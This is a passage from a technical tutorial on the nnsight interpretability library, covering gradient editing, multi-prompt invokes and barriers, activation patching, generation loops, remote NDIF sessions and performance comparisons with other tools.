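PyTorch stores W₂ with two rows and ten columns, so the gradient is the sum of each column. If the first column contains 0.3 and −0.1, the first entry of `dh` is 0.2. The following line should print `True` for any input, because neither the input nor the biases appear in the formula:

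```python
print(torch.allclose(dh[0], second.weight.sum(dim=0)))
```

`dy` is simply two ones, since each output counts once in the sum.

The gradient also predicts the effect of an intervention. Setting h to zero changes L by exactly −Σⱼ hⱼ · ∂L/∂hⱼ here, because the second layer is linear. In a real language model this formula is only an approximation, but attribution patching uses it to estimate the effects of many interventions from one backward pass.

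Gradients must be accessed in the reverse of forward-pass order, so `y.grad` comes before `h.grad`. If the two lines were swapped, the backward pass would already have moved past the gradient of `y` when the code tried to access it, and nnsight would raise the "Execution complete but" error. The message identifies the tensor by a long number instead of a module path, which makes this mistake harder to recognise than its forward-pass equivalent.

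PyTorch calculates gradients only for tensors that require them. A model with trainable weights normally produces such tensors. If the user has frozen the weights with `requires_grad_(False)`, as in the paper's gradient examples, they must call `h.requires_grad_(True)` before the model continues.

### Changing gradients and repeating the backward pass

The user can edit a gradient during the backward pass. Adding `h.grad[:] = 0` at the end of the inner block stops the gradient at the hidden layer. The first layer's weights and bias then receive zero gradients, while the second layer's are unaffected. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give an example for the old engine that zeroes the gradient at the first layer and doubles it at the second. Without the zeroing, the gradient at the hidden layer would also have doubled, to twice the column sums.

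In-place edits can overwrite saved gradients as well as saved activations. The guide's example saves `hs.grad` without cloning it and then sets it to zero, so the saved gradient is probably all zeros. Saving a copy with `hs.grad.clone().save()` avoids this.

PyTorch normally discards the intermediate results of the forward pass after one backward pass. To run a second backward pass, the user sets `retain_graph=True` in the first. The "graph" is PyTorch's own record of the computation, not nnsight's old intervention graph. NDIF's *NNsight Best Practices* demonstrates the option with two losses, the sum of the logits and the square of that sum, and confirms that their gradients differ. For the toy network, if S is the sum of the outputs, the second gradient is 2S times the first by the chain rule.

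The backward block also works outside a trace. The user saves the activation and the logits in the trace, looks at the results, and then opens `with loss.backward():`. This is useful when the choice of loss depends on what the model predicted.

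## Several prompts, generation steps and sessions, and what they cost

Each trace so far has run the model once on one input. Many experiments need more, because they compare prompts or follow the model as it generates several tokens. Invokes put several prompts into one forward pass, `generate()` runs the repeated passes that produce new text, and sessions connect separate traces.

### Several prompts in one forward pass

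An invoke is a block inside a trace that adds one or more prompts and contains the interventions for them. `model.trace("Hello")` creates a single invoke automatically. To use several, the user calls `trace()` without a prompt and opens the invokes inside it, here on GPT-2:

```python
with model.trace() as tracer:
    with tracer.invoke("The Eiffel Tower is in"):
        one = model.transformer.h[-1].output.save()
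    with tracer.invoke(["The Great Wall is in", "Big Ben is in"]):
        two = model.transformer.h[-1].output.save()
    with tracer.invoke():
        three = model.transformer.h[-1].output.save()
```

nnsight joins the three prompts into one batch and runs the model once. Each invoke sees only its own rows, so `one` has one row and `two` has two. The last invoke has no prompt of its own. Such an empty invoke sees the whole batch, so `three` has three rows.

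The prompts differ in length, and nnsight pads the shorter ones to match the longest, which has seven tokens, so all three results have seven positions per row. A similar example in NNsight's README for 0.8.4 uses position `-1` for the last token of two prompts with different lengths. This is correct only if the padding is on the left, so counting positions from the end is safer than counting from the start.

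Invokes share a single forward pass. The batching section of the *NNsight AI Agent Guide* and the 0.8.4 README both describe it this way, and an empty invoke could not return all three rows otherwise. The guide contradicts this in one place, where it calls invokes "separate forward passes". Each invoke has its own worker thread, so the forward-order rule applies to each one separately.

`LanguageModel` includes code to combine several prompts. The basic `NNsight` class does not, so it raises a `NotImplementedError` on a second invoke with an input. One invoke with an input and any number of empty ones work on every model. The invoke with the input has to come first, and invokes cannot be nested.

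### Activation patching and barriers

Activation patching copies an activation from one prompt into the run of another. If the prediction changes, the copied activation contains information that the model uses for its answer. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues demonstrate this on Llama-3.1-8B, which completes "The Louvre is located in the city of" with "Paris". They take the output of `layers[5]` at the last token of "Colosseum" in a matching prompt and copy it to the last token of "Louvre". The model then answers "Rome".

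Their code passes both prompts as a list and selects rows and positions by number, with position 5 for "Colosseum" and 6 for "Louvre". At least one of these numbers appears to be wrong, because both names should end at the same position. The hook version of the experiment pads the prompts on the left, so they line up at the end, and the words after the two names are identical. Six tokens follow each name, so the last token of each name is at position `-7`.

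With invokes, the user does not need row numbers:

```python
layer = model.model.layers[5]
with model.trace() as tracer:
    barrier = tracer.barrier(2)
    with tracer.invoke("The Colosseum is located in the city of"):
        donor = layer.output[:, -7]
        barrier()
    with tracer.invoke("The Louvre is located in the city of"):
        barrier()
        layer.output[:, -7] = donor
        patched = model.lm_head.output[0, -1].argmax(-1).save()
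```

This version assumes the layer returns a plain tensor. A third invoke, with the Louvre prompt and no edit, would add a control to the same forward pass.

The barrier is necessary because both invokes use the same layer, which runs only once. Python evaluates the right side of an assignment first, so the second thread needs `donor` before it requests the layer's output. If the first thread has not yet received its own rows, `donor` does not exist and the user gets a `NameError`. `tracer.barrier(2)` creates a barrier for two invokes. The second thread calls `barrier()` and waits until the first has stored `donor` and called it too. The model is still at `layers[5]` then, so the edit takes effect before the next layer runs.

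The guide recommends a barrier whenever two invokes share a value and both use the same module. Two of its examples swap word embeddings between invokes without a barrier, but the guide says elsewhere that the same swap fails without one, so adding it is the safe choice.

A barrier cannot pass a value from a later layer to an earlier one. If `donor` came from `layers[20]`, the second thread would wait until `layers[5]` had already run, so that experiment needs two forward passes.

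### Generating several tokens

`model.trace()` runs one forward pass, which gives scores for one next token per prompt. `model.generate()` repeats the process, with one pass for each new token:

```python
with model.generate("The Eiffel Tower is in", max_new_tokens=3) as tracer:
    tokens = nnsight.save([])
    for step in tracer.iter[:3]:
        tokens.append(model.output.logits[0, -1].argmax(-1))
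    ids = tracer.result.save()
```

`tracer.iter[:3]` goes through the first three generation steps, and the loop collects the highest-scoring token at each. `tracer.result` is what `generate()` returns, here the token numbers of the prompt and its continuation. In the 0.8.4 README, GPT-2 continues this prompt with "the middle of". If the model always chooses the highest-scoring token, `tokens` should match the last three entries of `ids`.

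By default, Hugging Face models store intermediate results between steps, so only the first pass processes the whole prompt. A layer's output has seven positions in that pass and one in each later pass. Position `-1` exists at every step, but an intervention at position 4 would fail from the second step on.

`tracer.iter` also accepts a single step, such as `iter[2]`, or a list of steps. The loop variable is the step number, so an ordinary `if step == 2:` can limit an edit to one step. The release notes for 0.5.13 still use `with tracer.iter[:30]:`, but the guide and the current README use `for`.

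A user who wants to edit every step in a `generate()` block should write a loop. According to a comment in the guide, interventions in the block apply to all steps by default, but this conflicts with the guide's description of the engine. There, the worker thread runs each line once, and its first request for a module refers to that module's first run. In the guide's example of `.next()`, which moves a module on to its next step, the first access also belongs to the first token.

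nnsight added `tracer.result` in version 0.5.8, in October 2025. As NDIF (2026) explains in its release notes, `model.output` covers only one generation step, so no module held the complete text. For language models, nnsight had solved this by passing the finished text through an empty module called `generator`, and older code reads it from `model.generator.output`. The developers would have had to add a similar module for every other method they wanted to support, whereas `tracer.result` works with any method of any wrapped model.

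### Code after an unbounded loop

`tracer.iter[:]` has no last step, so the loop waits for another one even after generation has ended:

```python
prompt = "The Eiffel Tower is in"
with model.generate(prompt, max_new_tokens=3) as tracer:
    for i in tracer.iter[:]:
        scores = model.lm_head.output[0, -1].save()
    ids = tracer.result.save()
```

The last line never runs. When the model finishes, nnsight issues a warning and drops the rest of the block. Python raises a `NameError` only later, when the script tries to use `ids`. `tracer.all()` has the same problem.

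One remedy is a bounded range, as in `iter[:3]`. It depends on the model actually reaching that number of steps, though. A model that ends its answer after two tokens would leave the loop waiting for a third. The other remedy is to put the later code in an empty invoke, which has its own thread:

```python
with model.generate(max_new_tokens=3) as tracer:
    with tracer.invoke(prompt):
        for i in tracer.iter[:]:
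            scores = model.lm_head.output[0, -1].save()
    with tracer.invoke():
        ids = tracer.result.save()
```

The prompt has to move from `generate()` to the first invoke. The guide recommends this fix, but its example reads `model.output` in the second invoke and names the result `final_logits`. A new thread starts counting at the first step, so that line probably returns the first step's logits instead of the last step's.

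### Sessions

A session runs several traces in order and lets later ones use values from earlier ones. This makes the backward patch from `layers[20]` to `layers[5]` possible:

```python
with model.session():
    with model.trace("The Colosseum is located in the city of"):
        donor = model.model.layers[20].output[:, -7]
    with model.trace("The Louvre is located in the city of"):
        model.model.layers[5].output[:, -7] = donor
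        patched = model.lm_head.output[0, -1].argmax(-1).save()
```

The first trace finishes before the second starts, so no barrier is necessary. `donor` doesn't need `.save()` either, because the script uses it only within the session. Using two traces requires a second forward pass.

On a local model, two separate traces would do the same job if the user saved `donor` in the first. Sessions matter more for remote work, because each trace with `remote=True` is a separate request to NDIF and waits in the queue for its model. `model.session(remote=True)` sends the whole session to NDIF as one request, which waits only once. The inner traces should not have `remote=True`. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues point out that the user also does not have to download `donor` after the first trace and upload it again for the second. Their LoRA example trains on ten batches of ten prompts in a single request.

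Saved values have to travel back over the network, so the guide suggests moving tensors to the CPU before saving them. For the same reason, the script in the example above downloads a single token number instead of the full logits. A user who does not want to wait can add `blocking=False` to a remote trace, get a job number back, and check for the result later.

### The cost of a local trace

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed the old engine against three other libraries. Besides TransformerLens, these were baukit, an earlier tool by Bau, and pyvene, in which users describe interventions through configuration settings. The test was activation patching on one batch of 32 examples from the Indirect Object Identification dataset. Its sentences mention two people and end just before a name, and the model has to work out which of the two received something. The machine had four Nvidia H100 GPUs.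 All times are in seconds:

| Library | Loading Llama-3.1-8B | Patching GPT2-XL | Patching Gemma-7B | Patching Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nnsight | 5.991 | 0.073 | 0.227 | 0.335 |
| baukit | 4.529 | 0.073 | 0.220 | 0.352 |
| pyvene | 5.736 | 0.074 | 0.222 | 0.348 |
| TransformerLens | 20.625 | 0.205 | 0.208 | 0.332 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, the slowest library took only 6% longer than the fastest. TransformerLens was notably slow to patch GPT2-XL. It was also notably slow to load models, probably because it converts the weights to its own format. The paper concludes that researchers with their own hardware should choose by features and ease of use. Its figures come from nnsight's developers and predate version 0.5, so they don't measure the overhead of the worker threads.

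According to the guide, the new engine takes about 0.3 milliseconds to set up a trace and 0.03 to 0.2 milliseconds for each access to an input or output. The set-up time doesn't depend on the model's size and is negligible compared with a forward pass that takes a third of a second.

The overhead of each trace matters for small models and for scripts with many traces. According to the guide, reading twelve layers takes about 6 milliseconds in twelve traces and 0.7 milliseconds in one. With a large model, running the model twelve times instead of once wastes more time than the overhead does.

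If an experiment needs only early layers, the user can call `tracer.stop()` to end the forward pass after the last one needed. NDIF's best-practices page lists the speedup as "often 2-5x", but it depends on where the user stops. Stopping a 32-layer model after six layers skips about four-fifths of the work, which is near the upper end of that range, while stopping near the last layer saves almost nothing.

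Version 0.5.13, from December 2025, made interventions faster in general and added three settings that can speed them up further. These are `PYMOUNT`, which controls the `.save()` method, trace caching, and `CROSS_INVOKER`, which stops invokes from sharing variables when set to `False`. NDIF's release notes don't include timings for these settings. By the time the guide was written, `PYMOUNT` made a negligible difference, but turning off variable sharing still saved a little time. The Colosseum example fails without sharing because its second invoke can't use `donor`.

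### The cost of a remote run

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared remote and local runs using OPT, a family of Meta models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. Local loading time grew almost in proportion to model size. NDIF had already loaded the models, so its loading time was negligible, but communication added a roughly constant delay to every patching run. Remote execution was faster for models with about 3 billion parameters or more.

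A constant delay cannot by itself make large models faster, so the advantage presumably comes from skipping the loading step. If so, the threshold applies to someone who loads a model for one experiment. A researcher who works with the same model all day waits for it to load only once, but would wait for the network on every remote run. The paper also leaves out the wait behind other users, which can take longer than the experiment on a busy service.

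The same paper compares NDIF with Petals, a system in which volunteers each host some of a large model's layers. Petals cannot run a user's interventions on its servers, so to patch an activation, the user's computer has to receive the activations at the chosen layer, change them and send them back. NDIF runs the intervention on the servers that host the model, so it can send back just the final measurement.

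The team tested both systems on a server with one Nvidia RTX A6000 GPU and a connection of about 60 megabytes per second. In ordinary inference, where both returned the final activations, they were about equally fast. NDIF was significantly faster at activation patching, because the other system had to send activations over the connection and back. For 32 prompts of 15 tokens in a model with 4,096 numbers per token, one layer's activations take up 3.9 megabytes at two bytes per number. Sending them takes roughly 0.07 seconds in each direction, and an experiment on many layers repeats the transfer for each one.

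### Generating text quickly with vLLM

Hugging Face's `transformers` is slow at producing large amounts of text. vLLM is much faster, partly because it keeps regrouping the tokens of many requests into efficient batches. nnsight's developers rebuilt their vLLM wrapper for version 0.5.13. It gained support for tensor parallelism, which splits each layer across several GPUs:

```python
from nnsight.modeling.vllm import VLLM
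model = VLLM("meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B", tensor_parallel_size=2)
with model.trace("The Eiffel Tower is in", max_tokens=8) as tracer:
    chosen = nnsight.save([])
    for i in tracer.iter[:8]:
        chosen.append(model.samples.output)
```

With this wrapper, `trace()` also handles generation. `model.logits` gives the scores at each step, and `model.samples` gives the tokens vLLM selected. Version 0.5.13 requires vLLM 0.12 or later, according to its release notes, and version 0.5.14 added the installation command `pip install nnsight[vllm]`.

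The most detailed speed test of this wrapper comes from *vLLM-Lens*, an April 2026 post introducing a competing vLLM plugin for reading and steering activations. The plugin's developers ran the benchmark themselves. Each tool generated 1,000 answers to prompts from the Alpaca dataset with OPT-30B on a single GPU and extracted one layer's activations for every token. vLLM-Lens was 10.6 times as fast as nnsight 0.6.3 on vLLM, 8.1 times as fast as plain `transformers` and 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens.

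Together, these ratios mean that nnsight on vLLM took about 30% longer than `transformers` without vLLM, even though vLLM is the faster engine. The vLLM-Lens developers attribute most of the slowdown to problems that a pending change to nnsight addressed. Those problems had also forced them to split the nnsight run into batches by hand to avoid running out of memory. In a provisional test of the changed version, nnsight matched vLLM-Lens on one GPU and was 1.9 times slower on four.

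vLLM-Lens's developers acknowledge in the post that they had tuned it on the same computing cluster they used for the benchmark. The task also suited their tool, which works only with the residual stream (the running activations that pass from layer to layer), while nnsight can reach any module. However, the developers could not get nnsight's vLLM wrapper to run across several machines without memory errors, even with small models. vLLM-Lens ran a test of lie-detection probes on Kimi-K2.5, a trillion-parameter model, in under four and a half minutes on four machines.

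A later post, Lin's *Introducing* (2026), presents interp-engine, which the interpretability platform Neuronpedia built on vLLM and released in August. Lin reports more than 40 times the throughput of `transformers` on DeepSeek-V4-Flash but gives no timings for nnsight, so the post does not settle how current versions of nnsight perform. Multiplying Lin's figure by the ratios from the vLLM-Lens test would not give a fair comparison, because the models and tasks differ. The guide's millisecond figures measure the overhead of a trace, not how much text a model generates per second. The README for 0.8.4 lists vLLM among the supported wrappers without any timings, so it is worth timing a small sample before a large run on that version.
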